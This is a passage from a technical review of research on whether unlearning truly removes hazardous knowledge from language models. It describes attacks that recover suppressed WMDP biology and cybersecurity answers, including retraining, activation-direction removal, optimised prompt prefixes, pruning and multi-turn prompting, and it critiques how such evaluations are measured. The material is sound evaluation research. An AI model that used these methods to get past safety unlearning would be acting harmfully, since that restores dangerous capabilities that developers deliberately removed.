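Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and ordinary training on false statements, one for each incorrect option of a question. For unlearning, they used plain statements that GPT-4o had written from the questions. For retraining and testing, they used the multiple-choice questions, since a model that has really lost a fact should be unable to give it in any format. The attacker retrained the model on 628 facts, and the test covered 157 others. They averaged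 two runs that tested different sets of facts, and put the margin of error at no more than 5.5 percentage points. Their main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep.

Few real attackers would have 628 correct answers on the subject they want the model to reveal. But the test is meant to detect surviving knowledge, and retraining on many facts makes it less likely to miss any.

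### What it means for information to be gone

Deeb and Roger define removal using mutual information. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the correct answer to a question. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0.$$

The paper's example is the year the World Health Organization was founded. It was 1948, but the year can be treated as a random variable by imagining a second world in which the WHO was founded in 1949 and all the training data reflects that. A developer in each world trains a model and then removes the founding year from it. The two sets of weights will differ because training involves chance, but if the removal is complete, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from.

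Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require meeting this demanding standard. A model that refuses to discuss the WHO fails it if the year is still somewhere in the weights. A model that always answers 1949 also fails, because the developer in the other world would have trained it to answer 1948. With only two options, anyone who knew the procedure could work out the right answer from the wrong one. The wrong-answer method in these experiments has a similar weakness, since it trains the model on every option except the correct one.

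The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a little general knowledge can rule out that the WHO is a million years old, and no developer would want a model to unlearn that knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this mutual information directly for billions of weights, but accuracy on $V$ puts a lower limit on it. Suppose that each question has four equally likely options, so that knowing an answer for certain is worth 2 bits. If an attacker reaches accuracy $a$, and $T$ contributed nothing to it, then a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

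$$I \ge 2 - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3, \qquad h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a),$$

in bits per question. An accuracy of 70% means that the weights hold at least 0.64 bits about the average answer. An accuracy of 25% gives a lower limit of zero, which is what complete removal would produce, but so would knowledge that the attack failed to reach.

### What retraining recovered

RMU and gradient difference both reduced accuracy on the forget set, and training on wrong answers reduced it less. For facts that the model knew from pretraining, its original training on large amounts of general text, RTT then brought accuracy back close to its starting level. Deeb and Roger measure this with the recovery rate. If $a_0$ and $a_u$ are the scores of the original and the unlearned model on $V$, both taken after RTT, then

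$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{a_u}{a_0}.$$

The researchers also retrain the original model, so that any benefit from practising the question format appears in both models' scores. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the methods failed only because they had to protect the model's other abilities. They ran RMU on Years at increasing strengths, and RTT restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates even when accuracy on the material to be kept had dropped to 25%. RTT often worked even when they left out the retain term. They also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy. A model trained with RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning, resisted the attack no better.

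For the birthdays, however, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers.

As a control, Deeb and Roger also applied RTT to a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%, or 49 correct answers out of 157. Guessing would give about 39 on average, and would reach 49 in roughly one run in twenty. Since the 49 was also the best result of a search, there is little sign that knowing some birthdays helps with the others.

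For this dataset, the control addresses the objection from Feng and colleagues that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. It is much harder to run for the other three datasets because it requires a comparable model that did not learn those facts in pretraining. The case for the independence of their facts therefore depends on filtering and judgement.

### Why guessing keeps the recovery rate above zero

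A recovery rate below 35% does not mean that up to a third of the knowledge survived, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the original model scores 80% on a four-option test after retraining. The table shows four possible scores for the unlearned model.

| Unlearned model's accuracy after retraining (invented) | Recovery rate | Recovery rate corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31% | 0% |
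| 30% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 63% | 45% |
| 70% | 88% | 82% |

A model that has lost everything still gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing, so its recovery rate is 25/80, or 31%. The corrected rate subtracts the 25 points for guessing from both scores before dividing. In the second row, this gives 5/55, or 9%.

The correction reduces low rates much more than high ones. A rate of 88% falls only to 82% here, and would still be 76% if the original model had scored just 50%. Deeb and Roger's finding about pretrained facts therefore still holds, although the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat below 88%.

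Their finding about birthdays changes more, because a model that never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy. If the original model knew nearly all of them, as seems likely, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed almost everything that RTT could detect.

### Facts hidden on purpose

Another possible explanation is that RTT cannot recover birthdays learned through fine-tuning, even when they are still in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran a test that makes this less likely. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and used gradient difference on the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The information must still have been in the weights, because unlearning had not changed the layers that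 stored it.

The hiding also had to be more selective than usual, because the retain set consisted of other invented birthdays. The model had to suppress birthdays for some people while still giving them for others, which should make an attack that relies on a shared habit less effective. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and 82% on those to be kept. RTT quickly raised the 35% to 83%.

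RTT can recover fine-tuned birthdays that are known to be present, so its failure in the main experiment is better evidence that the birthdays were gone. However, the hiding was artificial, and it took many attempts to get the unlearning to work at all. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result carries over to more natural cases.

### Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning

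Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They cite Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), who found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A little further training can bring the original capability back.

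This fits the birthdays only loosely, because they were new information rather than a new way of using an old capability. It fits the pretrained facts better, because unlearning by fine-tuning may put a wrapper over the old knowledge, and RTT may then remove that wrapper.

The source of the knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The same birthdays could be recovered after RMU, and Hu and colleagues recovered the titles of invented books in TOFU, although the text they retrained on included other facts about the same authors.

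Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that handle both images and text. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, and taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning. When they applied NPO with identical settings, knowledge of the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data. Knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others wrecked the model. These results concern how quickly the models stop giving the right answers, and Chew and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring the answers back. (They also prove, under strong assumptions, that only pretrained knowledge is necessarily costly to remove, a result covered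 later with the other theorems.)

In text-only models, *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, while methods for editing individual facts seemed to work better on pretrained knowledge. This evidence is weaker because the two datasets compared also differ in other ways.

The contrast matters because, as *PULSE* (2025) points out, TOFU and several other common benchmarks test only knowledge that a model gained through fine-tuning. Failure on such a benchmark is still informative, since removing fine-tuned knowledge is probably easier than removing pretrained knowledge. But a method that succeeds may not work on hazardous knowledge from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained knowledge.

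Their evidence for the contrast is thin. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and RTT did recover the information with that version. The result changed when they corrected the data after a reviewer's question. In a forum post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger cautions that the result comes from a single dataset.

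### How later studies divide the facts

Several later papers have adopted this design. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) keeps the split of 80% for the attacker and 20% for the test. *RepSelect* (2026) gives the attacker half of the questions. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the attacker gets 10% or 30% of the forget set. In the worst case, retraining on 10% raised accuracy on the remaining facts from 0% to more than 60%.

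*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which also uses RTT and the Years dataset, compares methods using models that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. These models are chosen from versions saved at many points during unlearning. Without this matching, the rise in accuracy after an attack would be hard to interpret, since one model might start at 30% and another at 45%.

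Experimenters can easily choose facts that are not independent. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts about athletes in language models, retrained the models on half of the edited facts and tested them on the other half. In one task they picked athletes at random from three sports, so knowing one athlete's sport does little to help predict another's. In a second task they took all the athletes in one sport, such as basketball, and changed their sport to golf. Every correct answer is then "basketball", so the half used for retraining reveals the rest. A model that had lost this knowledge could still do well after retraining, so recovery in the second task would be poor evidence that the edit had only suppressed the knowledge.

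### When a failed attack proves little

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low score after RTT does not prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not recover the others.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) think that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism, an "inhibitor", that suppresses the whole forget set, and that retraining on any part of the set switches it off. To create several inhibitors, they divide the forget set into parts A, B and C and unlearn them in stages. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, the second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the last unlearns all three.

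In a test of this procedure with RMU on Zephyr-7B, retraining on multiple-choice questions about B improved accuracy on C but not on A. That result alone doesn't show that the model had lost A for good. Retraining on ordinary text recovered more. Retraining on later parts this way raised accuracy on earlier parts by 10% on average, compared with 5% for standard RMU. The multiple-choice attack had probably left some knowledge unrecovered, although ordinary text may also have taught the model some of the answers.

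Qian and colleagues also reproduced the basic effect of RTT in two very small models. One model, which classified points on a plane, had 2% accuracy on group A after they unlearned groups A and B, and 93% after they retrained it on B alone. This gives only limited support to the idea of a shared inhibitor, because the effect was much weaker when the groups were further apart. Some of the recovery was probably ordinary generalisation from one group to its neighbours, which using independent facts should rule out.

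RTT also cannot test whether a model has lost a skill. Testing the ability to program, for example, would require dividing programming into parts so that practising four taught nothing about the fifth. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason, so on hazardous topics the 88% figure applies to separate facts, not to skills such as working out what code does.

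## Experiments that extract knowledge through prompts and internal activations

A relearning attack always leaves some doubt about whether the new training taught the model the answers. In an extraction attack, the attacker changes the prompt, or reads or alters the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. Any knowledge that comes out therefore seems to have been in the weights already. *REBEL* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that bring back unlearned answers. Its premise is that if unlearning truly removed the knowledge, no prompt should reliably elicit it.

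The inequality used for relearning attacks also applies here, with the attacker's own material in place of the relearning data. A plain request or a translated question adds almost no information about the removed knowledge, but a prompt optimised by a program may add more, because it could supply answers to the model. The next section discusses this objection.

Łucki and colleagues ran three attacks of this kind on the same Zephyr-7B models they fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

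| | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised prompt prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

### Reading answers from intermediate layers

A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. If unlearning only blocks the correct answer near the output, its multiple-choice letter may still be visible in earlier layers. In the original Zephyr-7B, that letter becomes visible a little past the middle of the network.

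This method still recovered many answers from the refusal-trained model but almost none from the RMU model. The RMU model's best layer scored 31.8%, two points above the model's normal score, and picking the best of 32 layers raises a score slightly by chance. Li and colleagues had also found that RMU resists probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations. These tests alone would suggest that RMU, unlike refusal training, removed the knowledge.

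*What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether the model uses it. A successful reading is still good evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge. A failed reading is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because activations hold only what the model has computed from one prompt. RMU scrambles the activations early on, so facts stored in later layers could remain there without showing up in the activations that the lens reads.

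### Removing a direction from the activations

The next attack supports this explanation. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations, and that the model stops refusing when the component along that direction is removed. Łucki and colleagues looked for a similar direction in each layer of the unlearned models by comparing their average activations on hazardous questions with those of the original model.

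Removing these directions raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, and left its MMLU score at 57.3%. This is some of the best evidence that RMU suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. The attack removes the same directions for every question, so it is unlikely to be supplying hundreds of different answers itself. The result also fits RMU's design, since RMU trains the model to push its activations in one fixed direction and the attack removes that push.

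NPO and refusal training do not seem to depend so heavily on one direction per layer. The attack recovered less knowledge from both models, and their MMLU scores fell by 6.5 and 3 points. On cybersecurity, the attack destroyed the NPO model's general ability, reducing its MMLU score to 25.6%. Its WMDP score of 23.4% after the attack therefore doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge the model had retained after unlearning.

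Someone who has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one, so Łucki and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the unlearned model, comparing its activations on hazardous and harmless text. The RMU model still regained about two thirds of its lost accuracy, scoring between 52.5% and 54.6% depending on the harmless text. The NPO model scored between 42.2% and 49.4%.

### Optimised prompts

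An attacker with the weights can also use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes it answer. Li and colleagues had found that GCG, the best-known search of this type, did not work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to the way RMU works and found prefixes that raised accuracy when placed in front of any question. For RMU, accuracy rose by 24 points, or about 300 more correct answers, although the search used only six of the test questions.

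The standard attack, GCG, failed because RMU disturbs the model from the first word that resembles the forget set onward. When the researchers asked the RMU model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer", and soon produced nonsense. GCG tries to make a model begin its reply in a chosen way, but this model could not continue properly even when the researchers supplied part of a correct reply. The adapted search tries to stop the disturbance from starting. GCG was poorly suited to RMU, so its failure was not evidence that the knowledge had gone.

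A successful prefix can appear to fail when conditions change slightly. One prefix scored 51.4% with the model's chat formatting and 31.2% without it.

The prefixes did not restore a useful assistant. It was fairly easy to find one that made the RMU model write fluently about WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest test scores did not always restore fluent writing. At 53.9%, the model picks the right option much more often than before, but a malicious user would want more than correct multiple-choice answers.

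### Pruning

Łucki and colleagues also tried pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. Their paper's overview of methods lists pruning among the attacks that modify the weights, but another passage counts it among those that do not. They looked for weights that mattered for the hazardous text but not for general ability, and removed them. Removing 0.9% of all weights raised the RMU model's accuracy to 54.0%, removing 2.0% raised the NPO model's to 40.4%, and removing 2.4% raised the refusal-trained model's to 50.4%.

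Pruning edits the model, but it is closer to an extraction attack than to fine-tuning. Deleting a small share of the weights is very unlikely to give a model new knowledge of biology. More likely, the deleted weights were suppressing answers stored elsewhere in the model.

### A rise of 1750%

All of these attacks require access to the model's weights, at least during preparation. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, instead used prompts that anyone could type. They put worked examples from other school subjects before the question, reworded it, or translated it. They tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning with RMU or with LLMU, a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model close to the original on the retain set. They report that simple prompting raised accuracy by up to 1750%.

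That figure comes from the LLMU version of Llama, whose accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. (The rounded scores give an increase of 1680%.) The original model scored 46.6%, and even after the attack the unlearned model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

A model can score 1% on a four-option test because a failure to answer counts as wrong. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions that the model answered. The fourth column shows the approximate share of questions answered, calculated by dividing overall accuracy by this figure. The last three columns give each value before and after the most effective prompt.

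| Unlearned model and test | Original accuracy | Overall accuracy | Share answered (calculated) | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0%, 17.8% | 2%, 38% | 51.4%, 46.8% |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 71.0% | 3.0%, 37.4% | 5%, 77% | 59.4%, 48.6% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 71.0% | 10.8%, 21.3% | 36%, 70% | 29.6%, 30.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 66.3% | 14.6%, 29.3% | 37%, 91% | 39.1%, 32.1% |

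The 1750% rise is in how often the model answers. Its accuracy when it did answer fell slightly. The starting score was also low by design, since the researchers had tuned this model until it scored below 20%, so any prompt that gets more answers out of it produces a very large percentage increase.

The last column is more informative. After prompting, the LLMU version of Llama answered 77% of the biology questions and got nearly half of those right, which is far above guessing, so LLMU left much of the knowledge in place. The RMU models got only 30% to 32% of their answers right, so prompting recovered very little from them. Doshi and Stickland concluded that neither method truly unlearns, but their evidence for RMU comes from their fine-tuning results.

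### Longer conversations

People usually talk to a chatbot over several turns. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B by asking a WMDP question and then following up on the answer.

In one version of the test, the follow-up told the model whenever its answer was wrong. Accuracy on biology jumped from about 25% to about 70% for most of the models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. More than half of this jump needs no knowledge. A guesser who learns that the first choice was wrong has three options left, so the expected score is

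$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.50.$$

The remaining 20 points suggest that some knowledge survived. But a person who doesn't know the answer could not reliably tell the model that it was wrong.

Another version only asked the model to reconsider. This gives no hint, so random guessing would still score 25%. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 52.8% for a Llama model unlearned with NPO plus retain-set training, and from 25.0% to 41.5% for one unlearned with gradient ascent alone. The Zephyr models gained less, between 0.4 and 11 points. Neither Llama nor Zephyr improved when unlearned with RMU. These gains matter more than the larger ones from prompts that gave a hint, because an ordinary user could ask a model to reconsider.

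However, most of these unlearned models were too damaged to be useful. The original Llama scored 57.4% on MMLU, while its gradient ascent and NPO versions scored between 24.8% and 30.0%. They had lost most of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and asking them to reconsider may have restored some of that general ability along with the biology knowledge. Making the same request on MMLU questions would help separate the two effects.

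Pan and Wang also held five question-and-answer exchanges with each model before asking the test question. This raised biology scores by at most about 10 points. For Llama, exchanges about sociology worked about as well as ones about hazardous biology. For Zephyr, the format mattered more, and open-ended questions rarely had any effect.

The RMU models again seemed robust, but conversations about hazardous biology cut their MMLU scores from about 55% to between 23% and 25%. After such a conversation, an RMU model can't answer questions on any subject, so its low WMDP score isn't evidence that it has forgotten biology.

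### A stress test of five methods

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027; preprint August 2026) uses the highest score from three attacks as its main measure of robustness. One attack is the optimised prefix from Łucki and colleagues, which requires access to the model's weights. The other two use only scripted conversations. The researchers tested RMU, NPO and three newer methods: SimNPO, which is NPO without the reference model; OrthoGrad, which adjusts each unlearning step so that it conflicts less with the retain set; and ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that would show expertise in the subject.

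The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, except in the last column. The original Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% on WMDP biology and 60.1% on MMLU, and the original Zephyr-7B scored 65.9% and 58.7%.

| Model and method | No attack | Optimised prefix | Better of the two conversation attacks | MMLU, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 53.9% |
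| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 53.8% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 57.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% | 42.3% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 29.6% | 52.7% |

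The prefix gives the highest score in nine of the ten rows, so the headline scores mostly show what an attacker who has the weights can recover. The conversation attacks recovered almost nothing except from ELM on Zephyr. That model also reached 55.8% when the prompt began with worked examples from ordinary biology exams. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) had already found a similar weakness in ELM, where adding irrelevant filler text recovered up to 57.3% accuracy. RMU held up in that study, as did TAR, a method built to resist fine-tuning.

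The low scores in the fourth column are poor evidence of removal. For SimNPO on Llama, both conversation attacks gave exactly 24.67%, and several other models scored either 24.67% or 24.74% when worked examples came before the question. These models were probably giving the same letter every time. With the prefix, the SimNPO model on Llama scored 60.1%, so it still had the knowledge. SimNPO on Zephyr scored lower under every attack than with none, so its "worst-case" score of 41.4% understates what a user could get by asking directly.

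RMU performs best in this comparison, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Llama version lost 20 points on MMLU. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on the same public Zephyr model with the same kind of prefix, compared with 36.4% here. Prefix searches vary in how well they succeed, so the lower result does not invalidate the higher one.

Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth attack, in which another language model wrote the prompts, because those prompts often contained hints about the answer. Even when an attack doesn't change a model's weights, the knowledge it appears to extract may have come from the prompt.

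### What someone without the weights could obtain

Reading activations, removing directions and pruning all require access to the model itself, but someone without the weights can type in optimised text that someone else used them to find. Łucki and colleagues used the RMU model's activations to choose small changes to the wording of each question. The model then scored only 2.2 points below the original model on the same altered questions, whereas changes chosen without the activations barely helped. The altered questions also drew more answers from the NPO and refusal-trained models, and raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, by up to 29%. A company that keeps its weights private may therefore still be exposed if attackers can develop such questions on a similar open model.

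Using prompts alone, researchers recovered a good deal of knowledge from LLMU and from ELM on Zephyr, some from badly damaged gradient ascent and NPO models, and very little from RMU. These results may overstate what a user would see, because Pan and Wang, and Diamant and colleagues, scored the models by the probabilities of the four answer letters. A user who gets garbled text doesn't see those probabilities.

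Unlearning can also reveal what developers wanted to hide. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, the attacker has the retained data but can interact with the model only through prompts. The attack identified the forgotten people or things in every case and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, though not their answers. This matters most for privacy, where the name of the person who asked to be forgotten may itself be sensitive.

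## Experiments that test whether the attacks measure what they claim

When an attack raises an unlearned model's score, the answers may have been in the weights all along, or the attack may have supplied them. A higher multiple-choice score also doesn't guarantee that the model can give useful information. Feng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute ran experiments on both problems. They concluded that existing evaluations are inconclusive and can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is. They do not argue that unlearning works.

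### Fine-tuning that teaches

Feng and colleagues tested whether relearning data can teach a model the facts it is supposed to reveal. They produced TOFU-MCQ, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its original training data could not have included these authors, but its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

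Feng and colleagues expected no improvement because they thought each question concerned a different person. But TOFU-MCQ has ten questions about each author, and they don't say whether all ten stayed on the same side of the split. If the split was random, over a third of the held-out questions would be about an author who also appeared in a training set of 100 questions, and more than nine in ten with a training set of 500. Training on a question about where an author was born could easily help with one about her language. Phi-1.5 may also have learned to answer by letter, or picked up habits of the question writer that give away the correct option. The experiment shows that scores on this benchmark can rise without any surviving knowledge, but it doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

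None of them could explain the invented book titles that Hu and colleagues recovered, since practice at choosing between options can't teach a model to write "Le Petit Sultan". They are also unlikely to explain the recovery of Zephyr-7B's biology score. MMLU uses the same four-option format as WMDP, so a general gain in test-taking should appear there too. After fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, the three models tested by Łucki and colleagues gained between 18 and 33 points on biology but only 0.9 to 1.5 points on MMLU. (Feng and colleagues cite this attack but wrongly say that the five examples came from the retain set, an error covered later.)

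Fine-tuning on data from an unrelated field is even less likely to teach the model the unlearned material. In a small 2026 replication, one researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning for the three methods described earlier.

| Unlearning method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
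|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1%, 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8%, 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4%, 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |

After fine-tuning on maths problems, the RMU model regained more than 90% of its lost accuracy, while its MMLU score fell slightly. New biology knowledge can't explain the recovery, because maths problems don't teach biology, and neither can better test-taking, because that would have raised the MMLU score. The researcher treated the gradient difference result as confounded because fine-tuning also repaired that model's general ability, which makes it hard to say how selective the unlearning had been. But the maths problems didn't teach that model biology either, so much of its biology knowledge had probably survived the unlearning.

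*UNO* (2025) runs its relearning attack on unlearned image generators and on a retrained reference model, and compares how quickly they start producing the forgotten kind of image. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained model did, which is good evidence that some of the forgotten information had survived. Results on other datasets differed sharply, and each figure comes from a single run. The Phi-1.5 experiment measures the rise in a model that never had the knowledge, but doesn't compare it with the rise in an unlearned model.

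An attack that only teaches the model the facts it supplies should also produce high scores on those facts and little change elsewhere. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports this pattern for its own unlearning method when the attacker has part of the forget set.

### Relearning data in the wrong format

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that a relearning attack can miss knowledge a model still has. They took one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on full papers. They then fine-tuned each on retain-set material, once formatted as questions and once as papers. The models tended to recover knowledge from fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

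An attacker who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore choose the wrong kind of data, fail, and mistakenly conclude that the knowledge is gone. But the experiment can't show that the match itself made the difference, because the two models also differed in unlearning method, and NPO models might respond better to questions for some other reason. Running both methods on both formats would settle this.

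### Whether a prefix can carry the answers

Łucki and colleagues argue that their optimised prefixes can only reach knowledge that unlearning left in place. Feng and colleagues object that the prefix itself might contain the answers. With about 1,300 biology questions at 2 bits each, they estimate the information needed to answer 55% of them as

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

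The prefix has 100 tokens, and the model's vocabulary contains about 32,000 tokens to choose from, so the prefix can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The first figure is too high because it counts 2 bits for every correct answer, although guessing alone would get a quarter of the answers right. The formula used earlier for the birthdays and dates, $2 - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3$, also gives the smallest amount of information that could produce an accuracy of $a$ on a long test. At 53.9% accuracy, this is about 0.27 bits per question, or 350 bits for the whole test. The prefix can therefore hold about four times as much information as this accuracy requires, which makes the objection stronger than it appears from Feng and colleagues' own numbers.

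But a shopping list of 100 tokens has the same capacity and contains no biology. What matters is whether the answers could have got into the prefix. Let $X$ be the prefix, $K$ the answers to the questions that the search did not use, $\theta_u$ the unlearned weights, and $S$ everything else that the search had to work with. Since the search computes $X$ from $S$ and $\theta_u$,

$$I(K;X \mid \theta_u) \le I(K;S \mid \theta_u).$$

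The search for the prefix used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. It also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original Zephyr-7B, which could answer most of the test questions, but it made this comparison only on those six. That probably could not have revealed the answers to the roughly 300 other questions that the prefix added. The prefix more likely stopped RMU's disturbance, as its designers intended.

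Feng and colleagues tried to show that injection can happen in practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, and used this model to optimise a prefix on seven of the questions. They then put the prefix in front of every question and gave the test to the original model, which had not memorised the answers. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

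Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix carried knowledge into the model. It could instead have helped a small model use what it already knew, for example by making it less inclined to favour one answer letter. They do not report two checks that would help distinguish these explanations. The first is to test whether the same prefix also raises MMLU scores. The second is to optimise a prefix with a model that has memorised wrong answers. If the prefix carries answers, it should then push the ordinary model towards the wrong ones.

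On either explanation, the experiment weakens the argument based on prefixes. A prefix raised the ordinary Llama model's score by 14 points even though that model had not been made to unlearn anything. Some of the 24-point rise in the RMU model could therefore come from the same general effect. Łucki and colleagues give no score for the original Zephyr-7B with a prefix, which would have shown how much of the rise does.

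Feng and colleagues propose *minimal information injection*, the principle that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible. They recommend that researchers measure and disclose what an attack injects, and hold attackers to a fixed limit. They admit that their own two measures, counting bits and testing for improvement on unrelated questions, are rough.

A budget that only counts bits would work poorly. The directions that Łucki and colleagues removed from the activations consist of thousands of numbers per layer, and even light fine-tuning changes millions of weights, so both attacks would exceed any limit tight enough to rule out a prefix. Yet both can be built from material that contains almost no information about the answers. A budget based on how far the attack raises the score of a model that never had the knowledge would be more informative, though it would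 take more work to check.

### A right letter and a right answer

Feng and colleagues compare the usual scoring by letter with a second method, which picks the option whose full text $a$ has the highest log-probability after the question $q$ alone, averaged over its $|a|$ tokens:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q).$$

Fine-tuning tended to bring the model's score by answer letter back to its original level, but the score on written-out answers did not recover in the same way, especially for NPO models. With the optimised prefix, the model scored 53.9% by letter and 26.3% on written-out answers.

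The two scores are not on the same scale. A model that has to write an answer without seeing any options gets almost nothing right by luck, so 26.3% could represent a fair amount of knowledge, even though it looks like guessing. The better comparison is with the same unlearned model without the prefix, and Feng and colleagues found that the prefix made little difference to written answers.

Some gap between formats is normal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave five current models MMLU questions with and without answer options, and they scored 9.2 points higher with the options. Part of that gap may come from the marking, because a language model marked the open answers. Some questions also make no sense without their options, so *Deep Ignorance* (2025) had a language model sort the WMDP biology questions. Even so, a gap of nearly 28 points is three times the gap in ordinary models.

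A model that picks the right option much more often than chance has information about the answer, and if the attack did not supply that information, it was in the weights. Feng and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that these attacks cannot establish whether the information is really in the model. The gap between formats matters more for the safeguard claim, since an attacker needs more than the letter of the right option.

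Their last experiment uses a stricter test, the adversarial compression ratio. This is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio suggests that the model has memorised the text, because a short prompt is enough to reproduce it. They searched for these prompts on the original Zephyr-7B, one version unlearned with RMU and one with NPO, using the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject.

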